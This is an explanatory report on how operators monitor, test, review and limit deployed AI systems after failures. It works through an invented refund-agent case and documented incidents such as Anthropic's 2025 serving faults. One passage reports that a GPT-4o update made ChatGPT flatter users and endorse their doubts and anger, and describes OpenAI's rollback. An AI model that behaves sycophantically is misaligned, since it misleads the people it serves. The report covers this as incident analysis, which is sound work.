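# Monitoring, change control, human review and access limits after an AI failure: what firms add and how to rank it

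## AI failures in service and the controls added afterwards

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm or comes close to it. In one well-known case, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that nothing in the airline's system checked the chatbot's statements against the actual policy before a customer read them.

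After an AI failure, the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system for its customers or staff, usually adds controls. It can monitor the system more closely, test changes before releasing them, have people check the output, or limit what the system can access. Choosing among these controls is difficult because a deployed AI system has many parts that can change, some of which the operator does not control, and because the system can keep answering every request promptly while a growing share of its answers are wrong.

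### An invented example: the refund agent

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a retailer uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools, on its customer-service line. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and issues 2,000 refunds, averaging $80 each. About 1% of the refunds, or 20 a day, go to customers who weren't entitled to them. An employee then edits one line of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's messages. The share of wrong refunds rises to 5%, or 100 a day, and nobody notices for nine days.

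80 extra wrong refunds a day × $80 × 9 days = $57,600

The sum assumes that the wrong refunds are of average size and that the retailer recovers none of them. It excludes the 20 wrong refunds a day that the retailer was already paying. Small edits do cause this kind of trouble in practice. An instruction to keep replies short lowered the quality of Anthropic's coding tool in April 2026, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

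### What can change in a deployed system

The refund agent uses a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. It calculates each piece using numbers called weights, which its developer set by training it on large amounts of text. Other parts of the system also help determine what a customer gets. The right-hand column of the table below continues the invented example.

| Part | What it is | How a change could produce wrong refunds |
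|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers set in training | A newer model applies the returns policy more loosely |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions | A reworded line weakens the rule on late returns |
| Settings | Options such as reasoning effort, which governs how much working-out the model does before it answers | At lower effort, the agent skips the comparison of order date and return deadline |
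| Surrounding software | Code that routes requests, stores the conversation and filters text | The software drops the message in which the customer confirmed delivery |
| Retrieved data | Documents and records that the software fetches for the model | Last year's returns policy is still in the index |
| Tool permissions | The actions and records open to the agent | The refund tool starts accepting orders from outside sellers |
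| Serving hardware | The chips that run the model | A different chip type gives slightly different results on borderline cases |

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list many of the same parts and observe that current governance rules apply mainly to a model's weights, although many changes happen in the layers around them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe three incidents of this kind in 2025, in which Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, answered users under a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

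Faults in the surrounding software can be harder to see. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) found one while load-testing a gateway, the software that passes requests to several model suppliers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second write erased the turn added by the first. The model then answered from a history that was missing a turn.

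The OpenAI team behind the coding agent Codex investigated complaints from users in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that tests on each type of chip showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the team then removed. The team also found that accuracy fell as the software repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. It found no single large cause, and its headline product metrics had not immediately shown a problem.

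### Why ordinary checks stay green

An uptime check sends a request and confirms that an answer comes back quickly enough and without an error code, so a refund agent that pays the wrong customer still passes. Pandey and Singh call such failures silent because the server returns HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, and every health check passes. Loud failures produce crashes and error messages. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it illustrates how silent failures happen but is too small to show how common they are.

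In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap may reflect immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Among the severe incidents studied closely, 14.5% involved a service that returned a bad answer without an error. The rest were failed deployments and degraded performance, which are closer to what conventional monitoring is built to detect. Operators should therefore keep their uptime checks and add a way to detect bad answers that produce no error.

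Bajaj puts the silent share higher, classifying 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check. We should treat this number with some caution. One person assembled the collection, and court documents and press coverage probably favour failures that ran long enough to do public harm. Bajaj also defines AI failure broadly enough to include the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers a single production agent system, in which people reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Unit tests discovered almost none, but this follows from the definition, because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The more useful finding may be that detecting a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. Similarly, in the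 refund case, noticing the problem took nine days and restoring the old prompt took perhaps a few minutes.

### How these failures differ from software faults

Like conventional software, AI systems can fail silently. Three further features make their failures hard to catch. The most basic is that the same input can give different outputs.

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random with probability

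P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting. A higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, and a temperature near zero all but guarantees the top-scoring one. Even then the answers can differ. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that is enough to swap them, and all the text that follows builds on the swapped token.

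*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such differences to the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites measurements in which accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and runtime settings, even with random sampling switched off. The problems were hard, the answers were long and the calculations used a low-precision number format, so a short conversation about a refund may well vary less.

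A tester can therefore conclude little from one good result. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several versions of Anthropic's Claude. For some prompts, the response passed every check in one run and failed in another. Suppose someone at the retailer had tried the edited prompt on 20 refund cases, each with an independent 5% chance of going wrong. The chance of all 20 going right would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

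Quality also tends to fall gradually. After the edit, the refund agent still gets 95 refunds in 100 right. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that occasionally starts to ignore its instruction to list non-stop flights first. No error appears, and weeks pass before anyone connects the falling satisfaction scores with a cause. Early complaints are a weak signal. When Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

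Firms can detect a gradual shift by running a fixed set of requests through the old and new versions and calculating the share whose outcome differs. *RADE* (2026) defines this share as a measure of drift, with outcomes such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. A difference can be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests that someone should inspect. It also misses changes within an outcome. If both versions grant a refund but the new one pays twice the right amount, the request counts as unchanged.

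The last difference is who makes the change. A software firm normally keeps each outside component at a fixed version until it chooses to update. Chishti and colleagues argue that this arrangement fails with hosted models, because the supplier runs the model on its own machines and can alter it without changing its name or address. For instance, Abraham and Bucknall found that the model name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases over nineteen months.

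It is less certain how often suppliers change a model without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier serves a model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year, though the rate varied widely between suppliers and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. No supplier confirmed a specific change. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or software, and a shift in probabilities does not necessarily make the answers worse. Still, the results seem enough to show that a customer cannot assume a system is unchanged because its name is the same.

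Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues cite this as drift without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues note that the versions compared were explicitly different. The figure is therefore poor evidence of drift within a single version. It is evidence that successive versions can differ sharply, which is a good reason to test before switching.

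### Containment and corrective action

When a failure comes to light, the operator has to contain it and take corrective action. Containment means taking immediate steps to stop or limit the harm, such as switching off a feature. A corrective action is a lasting change meant to stop the failure recurring or to reduce its damage.

OpenAI took both containment and corrective action in spring 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. To contain the problem, the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night and the next day began rolling back to the last version known to work, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollback took about 24 hours. The corrective actions were to add tests for sycophancy to the release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

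It is easy to stop once the incident is over, without preventing a repeat. In the Microsoft records, code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. They ended 15.2% with a rollback and 22.4% with an improvised fix, and another 19.7% cleared up on their own. Chen and colleagues put this down to time pressure, which is reasonable while customers are suffering. Their figures cover only how each incident ended, so we cannot tell how many bugs were permanently fixed later. The retailer would also be tempted to stop early, because restoring the old prompt would end a loss of $6,400 a day, but another employee could still make a similar edit and cause the same loss.

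### Four families of control

Most corrective actions an operator can take fall into four groups, which differ in whether they can prevent a failure, detect it, limit the damage or reverse it.

| Family | What it means | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measuring the system's behaviour in use, with an alert threshold: a value at which a named person must act or an automatic step begins | Detect; also limit, if the automatic step stops the system |
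| Change control | Rules for proposing, testing, approving, releasing and reversing a change | Prevent, limit and reverse |
| Human review | A person checks an output or action, before or after it takes effect | Prevent if before; detect if after, in time to reverse some actions |
| Access limits | Restrictions on the data, tools and amounts of money within reach of an agent or employee | Prevent some actions outright; limit the damage from others |

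Change control covers only changes that somebody proposes. It misses a supplier's unannounced update or a policy document that has gone out of date, so an operator with strict release rules still needs monitoring.

In the refund case, the retailer's first chance to catch the problem was in change control, before the edit went live. Running several hundred past refund requests through the old and new prompts could have exposed the rise in errors. Failing that, the retailer could have used a gradual rollout, releasing the change to a small share of traffic first. If a tenth of conversations had used the new prompt, there would have been about 8 extra wrong refunds a day, totaling $640.

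Access limits applied to each payment could have stopped some of the wrong refunds. A refund tool that rejected every order past its return deadline would have blocked those that broke that rule, regardless of the prompt. A cap on total daily refunds would not have helped, because the agent issued 2,000 a day both before and after the edit.

For human review, an employee could have approved certain refunds before payment or checked a sample the following day. A random sample of 100 refunds from any day after the edit would contain five wrong ones on average, up from one before the edit.

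Monitoring could have detected the problem from the first day, but only if the retailer measured the share of wrong refunds, because response times and refund totals would have looked normal. An alert at the end of the second day and an immediate rollback of the prompt would have limited the extra cost to $12,800. To recover that money, the retailer would still have needed a record of which refunds were wrong and a way to reclaim them.

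## Containing the harm and finding which controls were missing

### What firms are publicly known to do

Most of what outsiders know about how firms respond to AI failures comes from the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. A language model listed the responses each article reported, whether from the firm, a court or anyone else, and gave each list up to five labels from a set of 32. It found no response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting fault removed nine more, leaving 6,893 classified records.

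Investigation was the most common label, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified records, depending on the collection. Restrictions on the system or its use appeared in about 20% to 25%.

Controls meant to stay in place seem to be rarer. In the AI Incident Database, five of them (monitoring after release, access management, staged deployment, testing and data governance) together accounted for about 630 labels across 1,127 records. Each label can appear only once per record, so each of the five appeared in about 11% of records on average, compared with 43% for investigation. In the AIAAIC repository, the average for the five was about 12%.

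All these percentages leave out the entries with no reported response. Of all 9,705 entries, 2,250 (23%) had an investigation label. Some of those investigations were probably not the firm's own. The model worked from the label names without their definitions, so it may have counted inquiries by police and regulators.

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to code 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and found an investigation in 34% of them. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 incidents, the media 77 and AI companies only 72, or 7% of the total.

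Across the same incidents, 54% had an acknowledgement, 15% had a remedy (a penalty or compensation), 28% had some reform, and 4% ended with a discontinued product or feature. The acknowledgements are mostly public statements by the party responsible, including denials and excuses as well as apologies. The reforms include content takedowns and product recalls, which are closer to containment than to corrective action. Xiao and colleagues note that removals leave the underlying design flaw in place, so similar harm may recur.

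Without takedowns and recalls, the reform figure falls to at most 22% of incidents. AI companies changed the design of a system in 112 incidents, about one in ten. Laws or policies changed in 79, and products or features were discontinued in 47. The 22% assumes that no incident had more than one of these changes.

### Limits of the public record

These counts probably understate what firms do, because firms seldom publish their engineering fixes or changes to monitoring, while reporters readily cover lawsuits and fines. Both research teams acknowledge this. The low figure for monitoring may therefore mean only that reporters rarely hear about these changes.

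The results also depend heavily on what counts as a response. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report that 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database have had a response since its editors began tagging responses in 2023. Popchanovska and colleagues extracted at least one response from 95% of the entries they studied in the same database (1,136 of 1,200). The editors tag only official public statements from the organisation or person allegedly responsible, while Popchanovska and colleagues also count court rulings, regulators' orders and, in some records, general safety advice to users.

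Their labels are also a matter of judgement. Two people independently labelled 300 of the records and chose identical sets of labels for only 81 (27%). They agreed on 66% of all the labels that either of them applied. The model agreed with each person more closely than they agreed with each other, so the more likely problem is that the 32 labels overlap. Xiao and colleagues' coders chose from only ten actions and agreed 93% of the time. We can probably trust the broad categories more than the fine ones.

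Neither study measured whether the responses worked, or even whether firms carried them out. Popchanovska and colleagues count an announced plan the same as a completed action, although plans can change. In one of their cases, the technology site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors came to light in some of them. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

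Public records are also a poor guide to causes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that reports of self-driving car accidents often lack the technical detail to distinguish one from another. Richards and colleagues describe an exception, the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published detailed reports on it, and a later study identified 24 sources of risk from the public accounts. An operator investigating its own failure can work at this level of detail if it has kept the evidence.

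### Choosing how to contain the harm

Suppose on the ninth day a warehouse clerk at the retailer compares returned parcels with refunds and finds several refunds for orders long past their return deadline. The retailer can disable the refund feature, restrict it, patch the prompt or roll back to the earlier version. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for an operator that already has the necessary switches and stored versions.

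| Step | In the refund case | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | Switch off the refund tool but let the agent keep answering questions | Minutes | Staff must handle all 2,000 refunds a day, about 1,900 of which the agent was getting right |
| Restrict | Let the agent pay refunds only on recent orders and send the rest to staff | Minutes if the limit is a setting, hours or days if it needs new code | Errors within the limit continue, and some customers wait longer |
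| Patch the prompt | Add a line restating the return deadline | Minutes to write, hours to test | The new line may cause other errors, such as refusing valid refunds |
| Roll back | Restore the previous prompt | Minutes for a prompt, up to a day or more for a large model | The retailer loses whatever the edit was meant to achieve |

Switching off the refund tool works whatever the cause of the errors, but rolling back the prompt works only if the prompt caused them. At first, the retailer might equally suspect a supplier's model update or an outdated policy document. Staff can check a sample of refunds from each of the past 14 days to see when the errors began. If the prompt edit was the only change around that time, rollback is a reasonable first step. Otherwise, it seems safer to disable or restrict the tool until someone finds the cause.

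Disabling a feature also stops the work that the system was doing well. If an employee needs five minutes to handle a refund, 2,000 refunds a day would take about 167 hours of staff time. The retailer could perhaps manage this for a day or two by taking staff off other work. On a larger scale, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for all users in Italy in 2023, after a data breach led the country's data protection authority to restrict the processing of their data. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, the service resumed that spring, after OpenAI had fixed several of the violations.

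A prompt patch is an untested edit to the same prompt, like the one that caused the failure. It also makes the investigation harder, because the prompt then contains two recent changes. Patches are appealing because anyone with access can write one in a few minutes, but they make most sense when there is no good earlier version to return to, or as a stopgap during a slower rollback, which is how OpenAI used one with GPT-4o.

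Rollback is usually the cleanest option, but the earlier version may no longer exist in full. If the supplier has updated the model since the edit, nobody has tested the old prompt with the new model. The returns policy may also have changed. The retailer should check a sample of refunds the day after the rollback to confirm that the problem is fixed. It should also look for wrong refunds that its bank has not yet paid out, as it may still be able to cancel them.

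The operator needs to act faster when harm is accumulating quickly or can't be undone. The extra wrong refunds cost about $267 an hour, so the retailer can take an hour to copy records before the rollback. If an agent were deleting customers' files, the operator should stop it before collecting evidence.

### What evidence to save first

Containment can destroy evidence. Restoring the old prompt may overwrite the new one, and many systems automatically delete detailed logs after a few days or weeks. The retailer should suspend that deletion and copy these records:

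- the full system prompt as the model received it, with the history of edits and the reason for each
- the model's name and version, its settings, and the version of the surrounding software
- the conversations, together with the policy documents and customer records that the software fetched, as they stood at the time
- every call to the refund tool, including the order number, the amount and the tool's reply
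- the alerts, dashboards, complaints and staff messages from the nine days.

The tool calls matter because the conversation records only what the agent told the customer, and an agent can pay a different amount from the one it promised. The dashboards and messages are easy to forget because they contain no trace of the fault, but investigators will need them to establish what each person could have known at the time.

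The retailer should save the logs of correct refunds as well as wrong ones, so that it can compare them. It should not count on recreating the failure later, because the agent's answers vary. The logs will contain customers' personal details, so the retailer should also limit who can read them.

With these records, the retailer can test whether the prompt edit was the cause. It disconnects the refund tool, so that no money moves, and runs 500 of the saved requests that led to refunds through both prompts. If the edit was responsible, about 5 refunds should be wrong under the old prompt and about 25 under the new one. If both prompts produce about 25, the investigators have to look for something else that changed.

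Missing version records can leave basic facts about an incident uncertain. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process, so the incident's exact start date is unknown.

Aviation deals with this problem by fitting recorders before anything goes wrong. Researchers have proposed a similar "ethical black box" for robots, and *AUDITA* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents that act for several parties. Its certified record is meant to support both a no-blame investigation and a legal account of how much harm each party caused. Using one record for both seems sensible, but the retailer should probably keep the two inquiries separate, because employees have good reason to say less if they expect their answers to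 be used against them.

### From the failure to the missing controls

An investigation can easily stop before it finds out why the error reached a customer or why it continued for nine days. It might conclude that an employee made a bad edit, or that the model "hallucinated", meaning that it made something up. Both may be accurate, but from them the firm would learn only that the employee should be more careful or that it should wait for a better model.

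Popchanovska and colleagues traced three US cases in which lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that an AI tool had made up. The reported consequences for individuals and firms were fines, costs and, in a Utah case, the dismissal of the law clerk who had prepared the filing. One lawyer promised to verify ChatGPT's output in future. The records contain no mention of lasting change at any of the law firms, such as a rule that someone must look up every citation before filing. In a California case, the judge asked the lawyers to explain the errors, and their revised brief still contained false citations.

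Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for taking an investigation further. She argues that investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen influence the data they collect and the causes they find (Leveson, 2004). Most accident models describe a chain of events, which works well when a part breaks. But the *STPA Handbook* points out that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between parts that are all working. The refund failure may be of this kind, since the model followed its prompt, the refund tool paid what the agent requested, and the employee had permission to make the edit.

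Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, organisation or device that can act on the process below it, and it needs feedback about that process to act well. Accidents happen when nobody has set or enforced a necessary limit, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late. Popchanovska and colleagues apply the model to firms that deny a problem. A denial delays the information that regulators and courts would need to step in.

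Investigators apply the model to an accident using CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* sets out the steps. Investigators name the hazard and the safety rule that the system broke. They describe the physical events, then examine the controller directly in charge and as many of the controllers above it as they need to explain what happened. For each controller, they record its responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs about the system, the circumstances in which it acted and any feedback it should have received but did not.

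The course applies these steps to the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, drawing on an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot. The crew tried to take off in the dark from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft, instead of runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots were easy to blame because they had not checked their compass heading against the runway and had broken the rule against unrelated conversation.

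Nelson asked why the pilots believed they were on the right runway. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their chart showed the old one. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the change, but Comair left it out of the flight paperwork. The control tower also left some of these notices out of its broadcast to pilots. A single tired controller was handling both tower and radar, and cleared the flight for take-off without confirming where it was. Managers had told the tower to use two controllers, but only verbally, and they did not check that it did. The airport assumed that confused pilots would report the problem, but had not set up a way for them to do so.

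Retraining the pilots would have left most of these gaps open. The course notes describe human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesign, and advise investigators to assume that people acted reasonably given their goals and what they knew. Saying the pilots should have checked the runway doesn't explain why they saw no need to.

This kind of analysis takes time, but an operator can do some of it in advance. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a companion method, STPA, which uses the same kind of diagram to look for hazards before an accident. With the diagram already drawn, the operator could identify the unsafe action and begin a CAST investigation sooner. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measured result.

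*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems, and warns that people may mistake a detailed analysis for evidence that a system is safe. The Comair case shows that CAST can uncover causes that a search for blame would miss, but not whether firms that use CAST have fewer repeat failures. CAST's main attraction for an operator may be that each gap it finds points to a control the operator could add.

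### Working through the refund agent

The retailer's investigators begin with the hazard. In an assignment for the same course, MIT OpenCourseWare advises students to describe a hazard as a state of the whole system rather than the behaviour of one part. "The agent misreads the returns policy" would be a poor choice because it directs attention to the model alone. A better version is "the retailer pays refunds to customers who are not entitled to them". The matching safety rule is that the retailer must not make such payments and must find out quickly if it does.

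They then ask who could have prevented or stopped the payments, and what information each of them had. The table continues the invented example.

| Who or what could have acted | Information available | Why nothing happened |
|---|---|---|
| The employee who edited the prompt | Three trial conversations, all with correct refunds | The employee thought the line affected only the agent's tone, and a dozen earlier edits had caused no trouble |
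| The refund tool | The order number and amount in each request | Its developers expected the agent to apply the returns policy, so they built in no checks |
| The support manager | Response times, satisfaction scores and the number of refunds | All three looked normal, and nobody had asked the manager to approve prompt edits |
| The finance team | Total refunds of about $160,000 a day | The total had not changed, and the team did not see individual cases |
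| The warehouse staff | Returned parcels and the refunds paid for them | They compared the two only once a fortnight |

The employee's behaviour was reasonable at the time, though it looks careless in hindsight. The support manager had asked for a friendlier tone before a busy weekend, and the retailer had given the employee no set of test cases. The three trial conversations were a poor check, because even after the edit, three refunds would all be correct about 86% of the time.

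The support manager relied on complaints to reveal serious problems. That works when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, because the customer has lost money and will probably object, but a customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it. The edit caused mistaken payments, so complaints did not reveal the problem, and handling them more attentively would not have helped much.

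Only the warehouse staff had information that could expose the wrong refunds, and they received it late. If the edit had gone live just after one of their fortnightly comparisons, the problem could have lasted two weeks instead of nine days.

From these gaps, the investigators draw up six candidate remedies:

1. A test gate for prompt edits would keep a new prompt from going live until it had passed a fixed set of past refund cases. The employee would no longer have to rely on a few trial conversations.
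2. A daily audited sample would have someone check a random selection of the previous day's refunds against the returns policy. The support manager would then have an estimate of the share of wrong refunds.
3. Approval of refunds over $200 would require an employee to agree to each larger refund before the retailer paid it.
4. Approval of every refund would extend the same check to all 2,000 refunds a day.
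5. A hard cap on refund size would make the refund tool reject any amount above a fixed limit, whatever the agent requested.
6. Staff retraining would teach employees that a change in wording can alter the agent's decisions as well as its tone.

The two kinds of approval and the cap all respond to the discovery that the refund tool paid whatever the agent requested, but they would not have been equally useful in this incident. The wrong refunds averaged $80, so most were probably too small to need approval at $200 or to reach a cap set above that. The investigators include the $200 approval and the cap because the tool had no upper limit, and a different error could have produced a few very large refunds.

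Retraining is the quickest of the six to announce, and it addresses a real misunderstanding. However, Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied organisational accidents, observed that "blame and train" relieves anxiety because people can see something being done, but may not make a system more resistant to the next accident. A retrained employee would know that wording matters but would still have no test cases to run, and the support manager and the finance team would see the same figures as before.

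## Setting monitoring signals and alert thresholds

When the agent began paying the wrong customers, there was no change in any of the figures that the retailer's support manager watched. A useful signal must change when the failure happens. It also needs an alert threshold and someone who knows what to do when the signal crosses it.

### What an operator can watch

Operators have no accepted monitoring standard to copy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshop results with a review of 87 papers. It reports a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and tools, and quotes one participant as saying it is "often unclear what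 exactly to monitor and how".

The report sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The retailer was tracking response times, which fall under operations, while the agent was issuing wrong refunds, which fall under functionality. The report mostly collects practitioners' opinions, so it is better evidence of what they find difficult than of which signals work.

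The table lists six signals that an operator can add. The middle column continues the invented example.

| Signal | In the refund case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audited samples of outputs | An employee checks some of the previous day's refunds against the returns policy | Rare errors, and errors that the employee also overlooks |
| Evaluations run on the live system | Software sends the agent several hundred past requests each day, with payments disabled, and compares its decisions with the right ones | Kinds of request that are not in the set |
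| User complaints | Staff count complaints about refunds by day | Errors that customers do not notice, or that benefit them |
| Tool-call patterns | Software counts how often the agent looks up the order date before paying | Wrong decisions that follow a correct lookup |
| Overrides and reversals | Staff record how often they overturn the agent's decision | Decisions that nobody looks at |
| Drift in inputs | Software tracks the mix of products and questions in customers' messages | Changes in the agent itself |

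An evaluation is a test that scores a system's behaviour on a fixed set of tasks. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the score is easier to interpret than a change in audit results, which come from different customers every day. But a fixed set goes out of date. If the retailer started selling furniture, the evaluation would contain no furniture returns until someone added them.

Monitoring tool-call patterns takes few resources and covers all 2,000 refunds. If the edited prompt led the agent to skip the date lookup, the number of lookups would fall on the first day, but it would stay the same if the agent still looked up the date and then excused the late return. Overrides are harder to interpret, since a fall can mean either that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. Monitoring input drift would not have helped in this incident, because the same customers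 were asking the same questions before and after the edit.

For the refund agent, the audit seems the best place to start because it directly measures the share of wrong refunds on real requests, whatever caused the errors.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped in the systems that serve Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic was already using evaluations, spot checks and canary releases (gradual rollouts that begin with a small group). The table summarises the company's own account.

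| Fault | Began | Effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong type of server, and the answers got worse | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

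The routing fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server while using the company's coding tool. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request went to a wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A low average may therefore have hidden a few users who repeatedly got bad answers.

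In December 2024, engineers noticed that their software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the compiler fault, a deeper problem in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the shortcut and whether debugging tools were switched on.

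User complaints were the signal that exposed the faults, but they did so slowly. In late August, frequent, persistent complaints led Anthropic to investigate. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routing change, which looked routine. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public status log, described two separate faults. The postmortem published by 17 September listed three. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

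The company says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. In an invented example, an evaluation has 1,000 tasks, the model normally passes 80% of them, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers. The fault affects eight tasks, and if four of them fail as a result, the score drops by 0.4 percentage points. That drop would be hard to detect because chance alone varies the score between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

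At the 16% peak, the same calculation gives an 8-point drop, which would be hard to miss. But the drop would appear only if the test requests went through the same routing as customers' requests. An evaluation on a separate test server would have kept giving normal scores.

Anthropic does not explain in detail why its canary releases failed to expose the faults. A likely reason is that a canary release depends on someone seeing a difference in the small group, and the evaluations were too noisy to show one. The routing fault also grew because of a change in traffic, which staff may not have thought to test as they would a new model.

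Privacy rules made the investigation harder because they limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported, and engineers needed those conversations to reproduce the faults. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops raised the same conflict. The retailer's auditors must also read customers' messages, but they could probably work with names and addresses hidden, since checking a refund requires only the order, the policy and the conversation.

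Afterwards, Anthropic announced evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Of these changes, running evaluations in production is the most directly relevant to the routing fault.

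InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (automatic checks of single pieces of code) and by a plan that simply relied more on evaluations. His criticism seems fair for the routing fault, because counting the short requests that arrived at long-context servers would have revealed it without anyone judging the quality of an answer. It is less convincing for the compiler fault, because a unit test might have passed when the surrounding operations were different. An operator should probably count what it can directly and use evaluations for the rest.

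Anthropic has not published the alert thresholds it now uses, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a fault must be to trigger an alert. The April 2026 instruction to keep replies short still lowered the quality of Claude Code, so the new measures did not stop every such fault from reaching users.

### Setting a threshold for the daily audit

Suppose the retailer checks a random sample of 200 of the previous day's 2,000 refunds. On average, the sample contains 2 wrong refunds at the normal error rate of 1%, and 10 after the bad edit. The count varies by chance, so the retailer needs an alert threshold high enough to avoid frequent false alarms but low enough to catch the fault quickly.

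If the average count is m, the Poisson distribution gives the approximate chance that a day's count X reaches a threshold c:

P(X ≥ c) = 1 − Σ_{j=0}^{c−1} e^(−m) m^j / j!

Setting m to 2 gives the chance of a false alarm, and setting it to 10 gives the chance of catching the fault on any one day.

| Alert at | Chance of a false alarm each day | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching the fault each day |
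|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong refunds | 5.3% | 19 days | 97% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 60 days | 93% |
| 7 | 0.45% | 220 days | 87% |
| 8 | 0.11% | 2.5 years | 78% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 59 years | 54% |

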